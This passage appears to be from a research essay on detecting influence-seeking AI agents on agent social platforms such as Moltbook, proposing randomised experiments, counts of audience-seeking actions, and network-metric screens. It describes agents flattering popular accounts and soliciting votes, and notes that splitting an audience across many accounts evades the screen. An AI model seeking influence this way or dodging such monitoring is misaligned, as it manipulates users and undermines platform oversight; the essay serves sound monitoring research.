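Randomly assigning starting followers would show how much of an agent's lead comes from its head start. An experiment could give 100 followers at the start to half the agents told to seek followers and half of those told nothing about them. If the head start quadruples later growth and the instruction raises it by 50%, most of the agents at the top will be there because of the head start, and a null model that leaves it out will mostly flag the wrong accounts. None of the experiments on agents described so far has randomly assigned starting followers.

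The designers of such an experiment have to decide what a head start includes. *Good Question!* (2026) describes one in which researchers randomly gave upvotes to questions on Stack Overflow, a programming site for people. An upvote there encourages the author and affects where the site displays the question, and the researchers treat it as a change to both. Likewise, an agent's followers on an agent platform might attract more followers because the number looks impressive or because followers see more of the agent's posts. Showing false follower counts, as suggested earlier, would isolate the first effect.

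Randomising the order of posts in a feed would help measure how visibility affects the number of comments a post gets. Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation already adds random noise to the order in which each agent sees posts, to stop all agents from crowding onto the same ones. If they saved those feeds, they could compare posts that the noise moved up with posts it moved down, and work out how many more comments a higher position brings.

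Changing the model behind a running account is another useful test, because the account's followers, history and instructions stay the same. If its growth changes when the model does, and similar accounts that kept their model show no such change, the model is responsible. Roytburg and Ippolito rotated models between simulations instead of switching them partway through, so they measured a model's appeal but not how changing the model affects an account that already has an audience.

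Researchers can learn how much agents follow the crowd by hiding the counts of other accounts or items, as in one condition of *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* can't isolate this effect because popularity counts were visible in every condition.

Hiding an agent's own karma and follower count comes closer to testing intent. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to gain followers should behave differently when it can't see whether it is gaining any. The operator could remove the numbers before they reach the model, or the platform could show some agents random numbers. No such experiment seems to exist for an agent platform. The nearest substitute is the shuffled-votes test by Li, Li and Zhou, which found that the average active agent on Moltbook didn't adjust to votes. Either test could miss an agent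 that follows a fixed plan for gaining followers, because such a plan needs no feedback.

### Comparing actions with influence gained

An agent's attempts to win an audience are a direct sign that it seeks influence, whether or not they work. Researchers could count how often an agent asks for votes or follows, unfollows accounts it had followed, flatters popular accounts, or changes subject after a post does well. Comparing these counts with the influence each agent gained would separate agents that sought influence from those that gained it without trying, which a follower count alone can't do.

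| | Little influence | Much influence |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts to win an audience | A seeker that failed or has just started | The best candidate for a successful seeker, possibly on its operator's orders |
| Few attempts | Most accounts | Useful, early, promoted or miscounted |

The four-post account with the most karma on Moltbook belongs in the bottom right. Across the site, Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between a post's upvotes and its length (r = 0.063) or whether it included a link (r = 0.018). Upvotes correlated somewhat more strongly with the number of comments (r = 0.317), which probably reflects visibility.

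Some agents state their aim in their profile. Li, Ma and colleagues list the profiles of the Moltbook accounts with the highest betweenness. The account in thirteenth place, osmarks, has about a thirteenth of the leader's betweenness and describes itself as "speedrunning Moltbook karma". Betweenness doesn't measure karma, and the line may be a joke by the operator, but a quick look at the profile reveals a stated goal that no centrality score would.

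The number of attempts has to be divided by the number of opportunities, because an agent that posts 500 times will make more requests for votes than one that posts five times. Platform records contain the posts an agent made but not the options it passed over, while the operator's logs can contain both. Wilson and colleagues had about 400 sessions for each of their agents, and each session was an opportunity for the agent to ask for followers or do something else.

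### Network metrics as a screen

Network metrics are most useful for choosing which agents to examine. In the example with 15 seekers, reading 163 accounts at random would give about a one in six chance of finding a seeker, while reading the 163 that the test flagged would find 12. The test needs no access to the model or its instructions, and it can't be fooled by an agent that lies about its motives. It also puts the agents with large audiences first, which makes sense even if none of them sought their audience, because a popular agent that recommends dangerous software is a problem whatever its intentions.

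A screen can flag an agent only after the agent has gained an unusual audience, so it misses influence-seeking agents while they are still easy to stop. An operator who knows the threshold can also divide an audience among ten accounts so that none stands out, and researchers would notice only if they could tell that the accounts belonged together.

False alarms would also lead to repeated checks on agents that run on an appealing model or give useful answers. In the example, 151 of the 163 flagged accounts had done nothing to warrant a check. If flagged accounts were penalized, for instance with lower placement in the feed, the penalty would affect many of the platform's best contributors.

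The closer study is also limited because outsiders have only the posts for most Moltbook accounts. A platform could follow up on 163 accounts in a few weeks if it required operators to keep their agents' instructions and logs and hand them over when an account was flagged. Without those records, a researcher could use the posts to rule out some of the flagged accounts, but often couldn't tell whether the remaining agents were seeking influence or carrying out an operator's instructions.
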